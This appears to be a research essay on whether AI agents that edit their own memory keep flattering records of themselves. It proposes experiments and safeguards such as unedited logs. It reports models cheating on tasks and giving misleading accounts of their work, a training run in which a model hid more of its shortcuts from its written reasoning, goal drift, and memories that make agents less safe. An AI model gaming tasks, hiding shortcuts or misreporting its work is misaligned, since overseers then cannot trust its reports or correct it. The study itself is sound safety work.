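People can also keep a steady view of themselves that isn't flattering. In his self-verification theory, proposed in the early 1980s, William Swann argued that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because this makes the world more predictable. If he is right, someone who thinks she is dull will look for people who agree. In a 1981 study by Swann and Stephen Read, people who thought themselves likable remembered more favourable remarks about themselves, and people who thought themselves dislikable remembered more unfavourable ones. Swann and colleagues reported in 1992 that married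 people with a low opinion of themselves were more committed to a spouse who shared it.

The memory result conflicts with the experiment described earlier, in which people who considered themselves unkind or untrustworthy still neglected criticism. Both motives may be at work, and their strength may depend on how certain people are of their faults. People can also remember criticism without being open to it. Someone who recalls every insult and dismisses every compliment may be as hard to correct as someone who is vain.

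### Keeping a goal while accepting criticism

We can't infer much about goals from either kind of evidence. D.B. could describe his character, but that doesn't show whether he still wanted the same things. People may also keep the same view of themselves while giving up a goal, or change that view to pursue a goal better.

Criticism can weaken people's commitment to a goal, which gives them a reason to forget the criticism. In a study by Stacey Finkelstein and Fishbach, students heard that their recycling habits were poor. The average student became less likely to donate to environmental causes, but members of an environmental club became more likely to. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach suggest that people who are committed to a goal can take criticism as a sign that they need to do more, while beginners take it as a sign that they don't care enough or can't succeed.

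Forgetting criticism might therefore help a beginner keep going, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Someone with a firm goal has less need to forget and may have good reason to remember. The more the researcher wants to publish sound work, the more she gains from learning that her statistics are careless. She would have to give up a flattering belief about herself, but she could still pursue her goal.

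## Would an AI agent that edits its own memory favour itself?

An agent might favour itself even without feeling threatened. In several experiments, language models judged their own work more leniently than the same work presented as someone else's, or stuck to an answer because it was their own. Some models also report successes they didn't have. But these studies didn't measure what an agent keeps about its own failures when it edits its memory.

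### How an agent keeps a memory

A language model uses what it learned in training, which is stored in numbers called weights, and the text it is currently working with, called the context, which is limited in length. The weights usually stay the same between tasks and the context starts empty, so the model has no record of earlier tasks. An agent that uses such a model to take actions, like running code, therefore needs a memory outside the model. This is often a file or database of notes.

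Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this as a loop. In slightly simplified form:

action = π(input, R(M, input), goals)

new M = U(M, input, action, feedback)

M is the stored memory, R retrieves the parts that seem relevant, π is the model that chooses what to do, and U updates the memory. Updating can mean adding an entry, condensing old entries, merging duplicates or deleting entries. The agent's notes affect its actions, which affect its later notes, so one bad entry can mislead it for a long time.

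Some agents follow fixed rules about what to keep, such as condensing the conversation every few turns. Others have commands for reading and writing notes, and the model decides when to use them. Developers can train the model to use these commands well.

*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgeMem, which has six commands for managing memory. Three add, update and delete entries in the long-term store. The other three copy entries from the store into the context, summarise part of the context, and filter out irrelevant parts of it.

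The researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. Each practice run has three stages. The agent first sees some facts in a casual conversation and can choose which to save in its store. The researchers then clear the context, but not the store, and send the agent irrelevant messages. Finally, they ask a question that requires the saved facts, and another model scores the answer. The agent also earns points for managing its context and store well, and loses points for faults such as running out of room.

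The agent makes several attempts at each question, and the training method compares their scores:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every step in a successful attempt gets the same +1, including saving a note long before the agent sees the question, which is how the agent learns what is worth saving.

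In a version built on a small model with seven billion parameters, training raised the average number of notes the agent added per task from 0.92 to 1.64. The agent also began to delete notes occasionally. After training, it scored an average of 42% on five sets of tasks, compared with 33% for the same system without the training and 28% for the model with no memory. But Yu and colleagues trained it on general-knowledge questions, so it learned to save facts about the world, and the results don't show what it would save about its own mistakes.

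### Where a flattering record could come from

Training could produce a flattering memory if flattering notes raise the agent's score. Training gives a boast in a successful attempt the same +1 as a useful note, and a boast in a failed attempt gets −1. If boasting doesn't affect the score, these should cancel out over many attempts. They won't cancel out if whoever gives the score relies on the agent's own account of its work.

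Suppose that during training, an agent gains 1 point for a false claim of success that the scorer misses, loses 1 point for one the scorer catches, and gets nothing for admitting failure. False claims then score better on average than admissions if the scorer catches fewer than half of them. An agent trained this way may also record false successes in its private notes. If the scorer instead checks the actual results, training should encourage accurate notes, because an agent that has recorded which repair crashed a program can avoid trying it again.

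AgeMem's main reward is for correct answers, which are known in advance, so the agent can gain little by overstating its success. Its other rewards could still discourage it from remembering failures. One rewards saving entries that count as high-quality and reusable, and a failed solution is less obviously reusable than a working one because it is useful only as a warning. Another rewards shortening the context while keeping whatever bears on the current question, and a failed attempt may no longer seem relevant once the agent has an answer. These extra rewards do affect what the agent stores. When Yu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the relevance of its notes, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 to 0.48.

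Some systems leave out failures by design. Du describes Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves each routine to a library as program code only after verifying that it works. This is a sensible way to build up skills, but an agent that judged its ability from the library alone would conclude that it always succeeds.

Condensing memories can also remove records of failure. Du calls the loss of uncommon details through repeated summaries "summarization drift". In his example, a user tells an agent never to call a company's live database directly. The instruction survives the first summary but is gone by the third, and the agent calls the database. Failed attempts could disappear the same way, since a summary of a day's work tends to describe what worked in the end.

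These losses compound. Suppose an agent keeps 90% of its successes and 60% of its failures each time it condenses its notes, the same shares as in the earlier example of selective memory. If p is its true success rate, a and b are the shares of successes and failures it keeps each time, and k is the number of times it has condensed them, the success rate in its notes is

paᵏ / (paᵏ + (1 − p)bᵏ)

If the true rate is 50%, this gives a recorded rate of 60% after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three. The agent's record of its oldest work therefore grows more flattering with each round, even if it summarises the same way each time.

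However, whether losing uncommon details flatters an agent depends on how often it succeeds. If it usually succeeds, the uncommon details are its failures, but if it usually fails, they are its successes, and condensing could make its record look worse than it was.

Retrieval could also introduce bias. Many systems retrieve the entries most similar to the current request. Du points out that if a user asks why something crashed, the agent may need the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not be the most similar entry. Likewise, an agent starting a job may search for how to do it and find only records of the times it went well. A database that can list every failure of a certain kind would avoid this, as long as the agent recorded the failures and searches for them.

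The model may also have learned from its training text to leave out failures. People rarely dwell on failed attempts in job applications or product announcements. A model that picked up this habit might leave failures out of a summary of anyone's work, not just its own.

Developers also train models to play a certain character, usually a capable and helpful assistant. An agent that stays in character could leave its mistakes out of its memory. But assistants often apologise, and an agent with that habit could record faults it doesn't have.

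### Do models judge their own work more kindly?

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested models that check their own work, as coding agents do when they review code they wrote. Models rated an action as safer and more correct when they believed they had taken it themselves than when the same action was described neutrally. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced and weaker for actions that came from a person or another model.

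A lack of the knowledge needed to spot the errors can't explain this result, because the model would lack that knowledge whoever had taken the action. An agent that writes its memory notes right after finishing a job does so when the bias is strongest, and if it sees nothing wrong with what it did, it has no failure to record.

Agents can also show a bias like choice-supportive memory in their evaluations. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that the bias was larger when the agents perceived themselves to be in control. It also varied greatly with the prompt's wording and with how much earlier context the agents kept, and it may be weaker in larger models. An agent's memory settings could therefore change how biased its judgments are.

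Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how a model behaves when it can or can't see its earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it about another model, which they had made up, and stated that model's accuracy. They said this other model had chosen the same answer or the opposite one, or they withheld its choice. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the trials, and in the rest they replaced it with "xx".

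| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds of advice combined | 32.5% | 13.1% |

When its first answer was visible and the advice didn't contradict it, Gemma never switched to a different answer. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although that answer contained no new information about the city.

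Gemma's bias depended on the model treating the answer as its own, and wasn't simply copying. In an easier task, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one, and Gemma rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. In another experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Mnemic neglect similarly depends on whether a description is about oneself or about Chris.

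The model may just tend to stay consistent, like the people who defended a jam they hadn't chosen, rather than protect a good opinion of itself. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. An agent that saves its conclusions without the reasons for them could become overconfident in this way each time it reads its notes.

The model's response to criticism was the opposite of self-protective. Suppose it is 75% confident, and a model that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

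0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56

That is a drop of 19 points, and it should keep its answer. But when its own answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have. A drop that large would take its confidence from 75% to about 27%, so it would switch answers. Supporting advice had about 1.1 times the effect it should have had.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval makes models too ready to defer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also stuck to answers it could see and overreacted to disagreement. An agent like this could give up a sound conclusion after reading a single objection in its notes, but keep a mistaken one if it had deleted the objections to it. What it kept in memory would then strongly affect how open to criticism it seemed.

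### Does GPT-4o reduce dissonance?

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o with the essay method from cognitive dissonance research. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject, and then rated him, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. In half of the second study's 900 runs, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they assigned the essay.

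The table shows how far the ratings moved from those after an unrelated essay, in standard deviations of all the ratings.

| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

GPT-4o's ratings moved toward whatever it had written, and further when it had an apparent choice. Lehr and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has something that works like a human sense of self, though they say it is unclear how closely its behaviour reflects human attitude change.

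They also offer a simpler explanation for much of the effect. A model predicts text from the text before it, so praise in the context will tend to lead to more praise. About three quarters of the shift appeared when the model had no choice, which fits this explanation well. Dissonance also requires a conflict between the essay and the model's view. Unless the model started out exactly neutral, one of the two essays agreed with its view, yet both moved its ratings.

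The extra shift under choice is harder to explain this way. Lehr and colleagues had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't account for the extra shift. But the instructions in the two conditions were worded differently, and the tested model may have responded to the wording without representing itself as having chosen anything.

GPT-4o may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of dissonance experiments, which its training text presumably included. In the large replication with people discussed earlier, having a choice made little difference, so GPT-4o matched the textbook account more closely than the people did. Lehr and colleagues report a d of up to 4.2, which would be enormous in research on people, but the effects are less impressive than they look because repeated runs of one model vary less than different people do, and this alone makes d larger.

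The essay stayed in the model's context throughout, so the study doesn't test memory. A follow-up could delete the essay and leave only a note that the model had chosen to write it, or that someone had ordered it to. If the ratings still shifted, and shifted more when the note described a choice, the praise in the essay couldn't be the cause.

### False reports of success

An agent can also record a success that never happened. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Fable cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. When peralice skimmed the attempts that the grader had marked as cheating, Fable's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. But Fable had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those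 in its code, and the difference affected what its solutions did.

This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a person reading the model's account was misled at first, a later session of the same agent could also be misled. That session would find a note describing a sound solution and have no reason to look at the code.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which would leave them with less to cover up. However, peralice also found that Fable's cheating on one task fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, so low rates in tests may not hold in ordinary use.

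Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that made a model less open about its shortcuts. The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

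If the signs of shortcuts track their real number, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. The pressure on its reasoning therefore probably caused the change, though the run was small and not part of any model Google released.

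This is evidence about disclosure, not memory. The model took the shortcut and left it out of its reasoning at the time. Nobody asked it later what it had done, and it had no notes to edit. Similarly, if the researcher in the opening example never mentions the complaint about her statistics, that doesn't show she has forgotten it.

An agent that edits its own memory, though, can end up forgetting what it fails to disclose. The researcher still remembers the complaint when she keeps quiet, but an agent that starts each session with an empty context has only its notes and whatever logs it can open. If it builds its notes from reasoning that leaves out a shortcut, it won't know about the shortcut in its next session. Training a model to hide its faults from others could therefore also hide them from the model itself.

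### Memories built to keep failures

Designers can also make an agent remember its failures. In Reflexion, a 2023 system that Du describes, the agent writes and stores a critique of its own performance after each attempt. Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without it. Some of the gain may have come from having more than one try. Still, the result shows that keeping criticism can accompany better performance, and training on real results would give an agent an incentive to keep it.

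An agent could store a lesson from every one of its failures and still have a flattering picture of itself, if it blamed the failures on something else. Du says that a coding assistant should remember that a certain API, a service its programs call on, is unreliable. That note is useful if it's true. But if the assistant had called the API incorrectly, it would be recording its own mistake as a fault in the API.

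Du recommends keeping the full raw records alongside any summaries. Like Darwin's golden rule, this would let someone check the agent's memory against what happened, but it wouldn't correct the agent's picture of itself unless the agent also consulted the records.

### A test of what agents keep

Researchers could adapt the mnemic neglect design to test directly whether an agent favours itself when it edits its own memory. They would collect 100 logs of real work, each containing ten successes and ten failures of similar length, detail and importance. They would make two copies of each log, identical except that one is labelled as the agent's own work and the other as another agent's. They would tell the agent that its notes would help with similar jobs in future, then have it condense each copy three times to a fixed length.

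The other agent should be the same kind of model with the same tools. Otherwise, the agent might learn less from the other agent's failures than from its own, which would be a good reason to keep fewer of them. The agent should condense the two copies in separate sessions, so that it can't remember one while working on the other. This is an advantage over experiments with people, who can't read the same list twice as if for the first time.

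Judges who don't know which copy the notes came from would then count how many successes and failures remained in them. They should separately count failures that had been rewritten as successes or blamed on something else, since counting these as missing would hide the distortion.

The table shows what two agents might keep. All the figures are invented.

| | Successes kept | Failures kept | Success rate in the notes |
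|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, own work | 70% | 45% | 61% |
| First agent, another's work | 68% | 60% | 53% |
| Second agent, own work | 70% | 45% | 61% |
| Second agent, another's work | 70% | 45% | 61% |

The measure of self-favouring is the gap between the shares of successes and failures an agent keeps from its own work, minus the same gap for the other agent's work. For the first agent, this is (70 − 45) − (68 − 60) = 17 points. Fifteen of these points come from keeping fewer of its own failures than of the other agent's, and two come from keeping more of its own successes, so the first agent shows something like self-protection with little self-enhancement.

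The measure is zero for the second agent because it drops failures from everyone's record. But in both agents' notes, their own success rate is 61%, when the true rate is 50%. So an agent's record of itself can be flattering even if the agent doesn't favour itself over others. Someone who only wants an agent to know its own record would have to fix both self-favouring and the general dropping of failures. Comparing how the agent treats its own failures and another agent's helps identify the cause.

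The uncertainty should be calculated from how much the difference varies between logs. If its standard deviation were 30 points, 100 logs would give a standard error of 3 points, and an average difference of 17 points would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Having the agent condense a single log a thousand times would give a precise estimate for that log, but not for others.

Further versions could separate the possible causes:

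| Change to the test | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent that a grader will, or won't, read its notes | Whether it leaves out failures to earn a better score |
| Compare the model before and after its training as an assistant | Whether the bias was already there from human text |
| Give the agent a modest character or a boastful one | Whether the bias depends on its persona |
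| Use logs in which most attempts fail | Whether condensing drops failures or just whatever is uncommon |
| Ask for a list of failures before condensing | Whether it overlooks failures or notices them and leaves them out |

The agent might not believe the labels, because it may recognise its own style in a log attributed to another agent. The researchers could have a different model reword all the logs, and could then ask the agent whose work it thinks it has read. They should also test the agent condensing its notes straight after doing the work itself, because *Self-Attribution Bias* found the strongest effect for actions a model had just produced. For comparison, a fresh copy of the model could condense the same log after being told that another agent did the work.

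The agent might also behave differently if it realises it is in a test, as Fable 5.2 did. The safest approach would be to study the notes agents make during ordinary work, with the permission of the people they work for, and to change only the label on the log.

The test could also compare important faults with unimportant ones, as the human experiments did. For a model trained to present itself as honest, it could compare failures of honesty with equally damaging failures of speed. If the agent kept the slow work in its notes about itself but dropped the dishonesty, and kept both in its notes about the other agent, its trained persona would be the most likely cause. This pattern would be the closest equivalent of mnemic neglect in an agent, but it wouldn't show that the agent felt threatened.

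## Would a flattering memory stabilise an AI agent's goals or shield them from correction?

A flattering memory would probably stabilise an agent's opinion of itself more than its goals. It could hide some of the evidence that the agent had gone wrong, but it couldn't by itself stop people from retraining the agent or removing its permissions. The main experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence on this, because none of them let an agent drop its own failures from memory and compared it with an agent that kept a full record.

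### Three ways to correct an agent

An agent's self-model covers its abilities, conduct and values, while its goals are whatever it acts to bring about. The self-model can fail to match the goals, and it can change while they stay the same. For example, a coding agent might call itself careful but act to close as many support tickets as it can. If it remembers each time it skipped its tests, it may stop calling itself careful but still close tickets just as fast.

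People can correct this agent by giving it something to read, such as a complaint, by retraining its weights, or by changing its instructions or permissions. A biased memory interferes with some of these methods more than others.

| Correction | How a biased memory could interfere |
|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | The agent deletes or softens the complaint, so later sessions start without it |
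| Retraining | The memory supplies the training data, or people rely on it when deciding whether to retrain |
| New instructions | The agent reads them, but records of its earlier conduct outweigh them |
| New permissions | It can't interfere if software outside the agent enforces them |

If an agent deletes a user's complaint from its memory, the user can make up for the deletion by repeating the complaint in every session. The agent might even give in too readily each time, as Gemma did when its first answer was hidden, and still have no record of the complaint the next day.

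A new instruction doesn't always change an agent's goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profit. They then changed the goal in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first. The models had a full record of their earlier trades, so a record doesn't have to be flattering to weaken the effect of a new instruction.

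Retraining bypasses an agent's memory unless the training data comes from it. In the earlier example of invented successes, 50 of the 500 remembered successes were actually failures. If developers trained an agent to imitate the successes in that record, one example in ten would teach it to repeat a failure. Other failures would be missing from the record, so training couldn't discourage them. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, warns that an agent trained on its own outputs could become more consistent but less responsive to outside correction.

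*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the models tested became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, such as coding problems they had set and solved. These data weren't flattering memories, so the result shows only that self-generated data can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Developers can avoid training on a biased memory by using logs that the agent can't edit.

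### Does a steady self-image keep conduct steady?

A flattering memory might stabilise an agent's goals because an agent that starts with an empty context has to learn from its notes what it is like. If the notes always describe a careful engineer, the agent may try to act like one in each session. If they also list every skipped test, the agent may conclude that it is the kind of engineer who skips tests, and skip more.

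Some evidence suggests that self-descriptions guide behaviour. Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a file describing it as careful and aware of uncertainty, then one describing it as concise and decisive. It answered five workplace questions, such as whether to install a security patch before all the data were in. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, and the average rose from 2.0 with the first file to 7.0 with the second.

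Other stored descriptions also affect agents' behaviour, including where they shouldn't. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or concern about cost in agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks to which those preferences didn't apply. Across eight models, the agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral.

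One objection is that an agent's goals may sit in its weights, where a note would have little effect on them. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with a written rule that favoured one value over another and code comments that gave reasons to break the rule. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to save time by not rechecking login tokens, and the comments gave security reasons for checking them, it broke the rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. Agents drifted much less when the rule favoured security and the comments gave reasons against it. The most likely explanation is that training had taught the models to value security, and the comments gave them a reason to act on it. If an explicit rule couldn't prevent this drift, a note about what the agents are like probably couldn't either.

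Conduct can also change while the self-description stays the same. In another part of Tallam's experiment, the agent had the decisive description while it stored memories of users who wanted fast, confident answers. Tallam then restored the careful description but left the memories. The score for decisiveness fell only to 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

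The agent's file again described it as careful, but its answers were still closer to the decisive style. However, the agent may just have been giving users what they had asked for.

Tallam repeated the test with two other models and 240 answers, measuring how far each answer's meaning moved from the original. About 80% of the change remained. But the memories in this version were 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, so they couldn't have carried over the decisive style from the earlier description. Because they were short, they may also have led the models to write short answers. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't distinguish a lasting change from the ordinary effect of adding text to the context.

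A flattering memory would make it harder to notice when an agent's conduct no longer matches its self-description. The coding agent could skip a few more tests each month, and none of its notes would contradict its description of itself as careful. Anyone who monitored the agent by reading that description would see no change.

### Good goals and bad goals

A memory that drops failures does so whatever the agent's goal is. Suppose two customer service agents both delete complaints, but one wants to solve customers' problems and the other wants high ratings. Both lose evidence that might have changed them, so the first keeps believing that it solves problems, and the second keeps believing that its high ratings prove it gives good service.

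The first agent is also worse off by its own standards, because it needs the complaints to find out which problems it hasn't solved. The second agent loses little by forgetting complaints that don't affect its ratings. A flattering memory may therefore protect a bad goal better than a good one. Menon and colleagues raise the related worry that agents with firmly held goals may also be harder to correct.

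### Goal drift over long tasks

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the investment fund simulation that Menon and colleagues later used. Its system prompt instructs the agent to pursue either profit or low emissions, while news stories and investor emails pressure it to pursue the other. Drift is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

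Arike and colleagues ran four models for 30 steps, with 20 random variations of the simulation. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the models' average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When the prompt stated the goal more forcefully, the models drifted less, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text). They also found that drift went together with a growing tendency to continue whatever pattern was already in the context, which an agent can do without any view of itself.

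Newer models did much better. In Menon and colleagues' version, which used a more explicit prompt, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when other models took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, several continued the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made it worse, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Developers have since released stronger models, which may be harder to lead astray.

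This is the best evidence for a selective memory, because it suggests that an accurate record of bad conduct can lead an agent to repeat it. Removing the bad trades from the context might have kept the later models pursuing their original goal. But an agent whose goal has drifted is a poor judge of which trades were bad. If it now cares about emissions, it will count its low-emission trades as successes and keep them. It would be safer to keep the whole record and have someone else mark the mistakes.

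### Agents that get worse as they remember more

Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of programming tasks and write down strategies from its experience. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context.

They also tested seven leading models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, giving them invented memories of past actions and the feedback each action had received. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had scored well before, even when it harmed the user or the business. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds to people who hadn't asked for them, because refunds had earned good ratings.

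Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that even memories of harmless tasks make agents less safe. They gave agents harmful tasks to do in a web browser with memories of ordinary web tasks, without those memories, or with extra instructions of the same length instead. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agent behaved harmfully.

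| | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |

The extra instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories mattered, not just their length. Zhao and colleagues explain that the memories are all about how to get things done, which makes the agent more inclined to act than to refuse.

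They then came closest to isolating selective retention by adding memories of 50 harmful tasks and controlling whether these showed the agent completing the tasks, refusing them, or doing some of each. With only completed tasks in memory, GPT-4o became steadily less safe. Refusals largely prevented this, even when mixed with completed tasks, but the agent then refused too often and succeeded at fewer harmless tasks.

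This shows that the kind of entry an agent keeps can change its conduct. But the researchers, not the agent, chose the entries, and refusing a harmful request isn't a failure that a flattering memory would leave out. They also didn't measure what the agent believed about itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents that store and reuse successful episodes, but compares them with agents that have no such memory, so any difference could come from having a memory at all rather than from leaving out the failures.

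An agent can also perform worse over time without any tendency to favour itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model then rewrote its stored lessons after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. After ten rounds it could solve only ten of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19.

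The same thing happened to stronger agents that could manage their memory freely. On a longer series of puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% but had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. These agents lost or garbled useful details, including some about their successes.

### Keeping half of everything

The remedies mainly correct the agent's model of itself. An agent with a bad goal could use an accurate record to pursue that goal more effectively, so people would still need to be able to retrain the agent and limit its permissions.

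Take the earlier case of an agent that succeeds half the time but believes it succeeds 60% of the time, because it keeps 90% of its successes and 60% of its failures. Now suppose that software outside the agent picks half of all episodes at random and keeps them whatever the agent does. The agent edits only the other half, so the shares that survive are

successes: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

failures: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

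The agent's belief falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, which removes more than half of the error. The benefit grows if the agent condenses its notes repeatedly. After three rounds, its recorded success rate would be 59% instead of the 77% calculated earlier.

The agent could judge itself more accurately still by using only the protected episodes. They are a random sample of its work, so on average they would show the true rate of 50%. With 1,000 episodes, 500 of them protected, the standard error would be about two percentage points. The agent shouldn't know in advance which episodes the software will keep, or it could take more care over those.

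Protecting only the failures would overcorrect slightly. An agent that succeeded half the time, and kept every failure but only 90% of its successes, would put its success rate at 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%.

### Logs the agent can't edit

A complete log would avoid these sampling problems, but the agent would have to read it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) linked each of an agent's lessons to a read-only log of the run it came from. Among tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% when it had only the lessons and 4.5% when it could also check the logs. Access to the logs also raised its average score from 87.0 to 90.2 and the cost of each task by about 17%.

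The agent chose when to open the records behind its lessons, and in the three simulated text worlds it did so in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Under its instructions, it had to check any lesson from a failed run, but it had to check a lesson from a success only if the lesson was unclear, conflicted with another or had led to a failed action. This rule is sensible for solving tasks, but it could leave a flattering lesson unchecked.

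Keeping everything also causes problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that raw logs grow without limit. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that errors spread when agents reuse flawed records as examples, and that storing every run made this worse over time. It is therefore safer to use an unedited log to check what happened than to have agents copy examples from it.

Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the agent may learn it again from its logs, which still contain what it did while following the lesson. They designed an agent that keeps its logs and results, writes fresh guidance for a task when it needs some, and then discards it. Across nine combinations of model and task, this agent succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for one that reused its logs directly and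 49.0% for one that stored its lessons.

An agent like this wouldn't build up a flattering self-description across tasks, because it would discard each description. It could still get a flattering picture from its logs, since two of its four ways of using them draw only on successes.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes converting an agent's memory and a trusted record into numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring how far the memory has moved from the record. This could give an early warning that the memory has changed. But "I called the service wrongly" and "the service failed" might score as very similar, although only the first admits a mistake.

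### A separate record keeper

Having another model write the agent's notes should reduce self-favouring, since models are most lenient about work they have just done. It wouldn't help if the second model drops failures from every agent's record, and that model may also have less information about why the agent acted as it did.

Wang and colleagues tested something similar on a simulated shopping task, using GPT-5.5 to screen another model's lessons before storing them. The success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the screened lessons to the agent that normally discards its guidance, the rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Using a second model also adds to the cost. In neither test did they measure whether the screening made the agent's record of itself more accurate.

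### Protecting failures and making them safe to admit

Agents often have practical reasons to remember their failures. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests each new lesson by replaying the decision it came from, with and without the lesson. It keeps lessons that make it more likely to repeat a good decision or avoid a bad one. The agent succeeded at 96.3% of simulated household tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best other method. But it stored lessons from good decisions as well as bad ones, so this result doesn't show how much the failures contributed. More direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, whose agents did better in two sets of tasks with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone. Neither study measured whether remembering mistakes steadies an agent's goals.

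Lessons from failures can also mislead, because the cause of a failure is often unclear. Without the logs, lessons from failed runs made Lee and colleagues' agents fail more than 9% of the tasks they could usually solve without memory. Access to the logs reduced this to 7.1% in one set and 8.9% in the other. A system that protects memories of failures should therefore protect the record of what happened and let the agent revise its explanation.

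People remembered more of their own faults after reading that traits can change, so it may help to present an agent's errors as fixable. The closest equivalent in training would be to score the agent on its results and never deduct points for recording a failure, which would give it less reason to leave failures out of its memory. But the agent might also become too relaxed about errors, since some, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file, can't be fixed.
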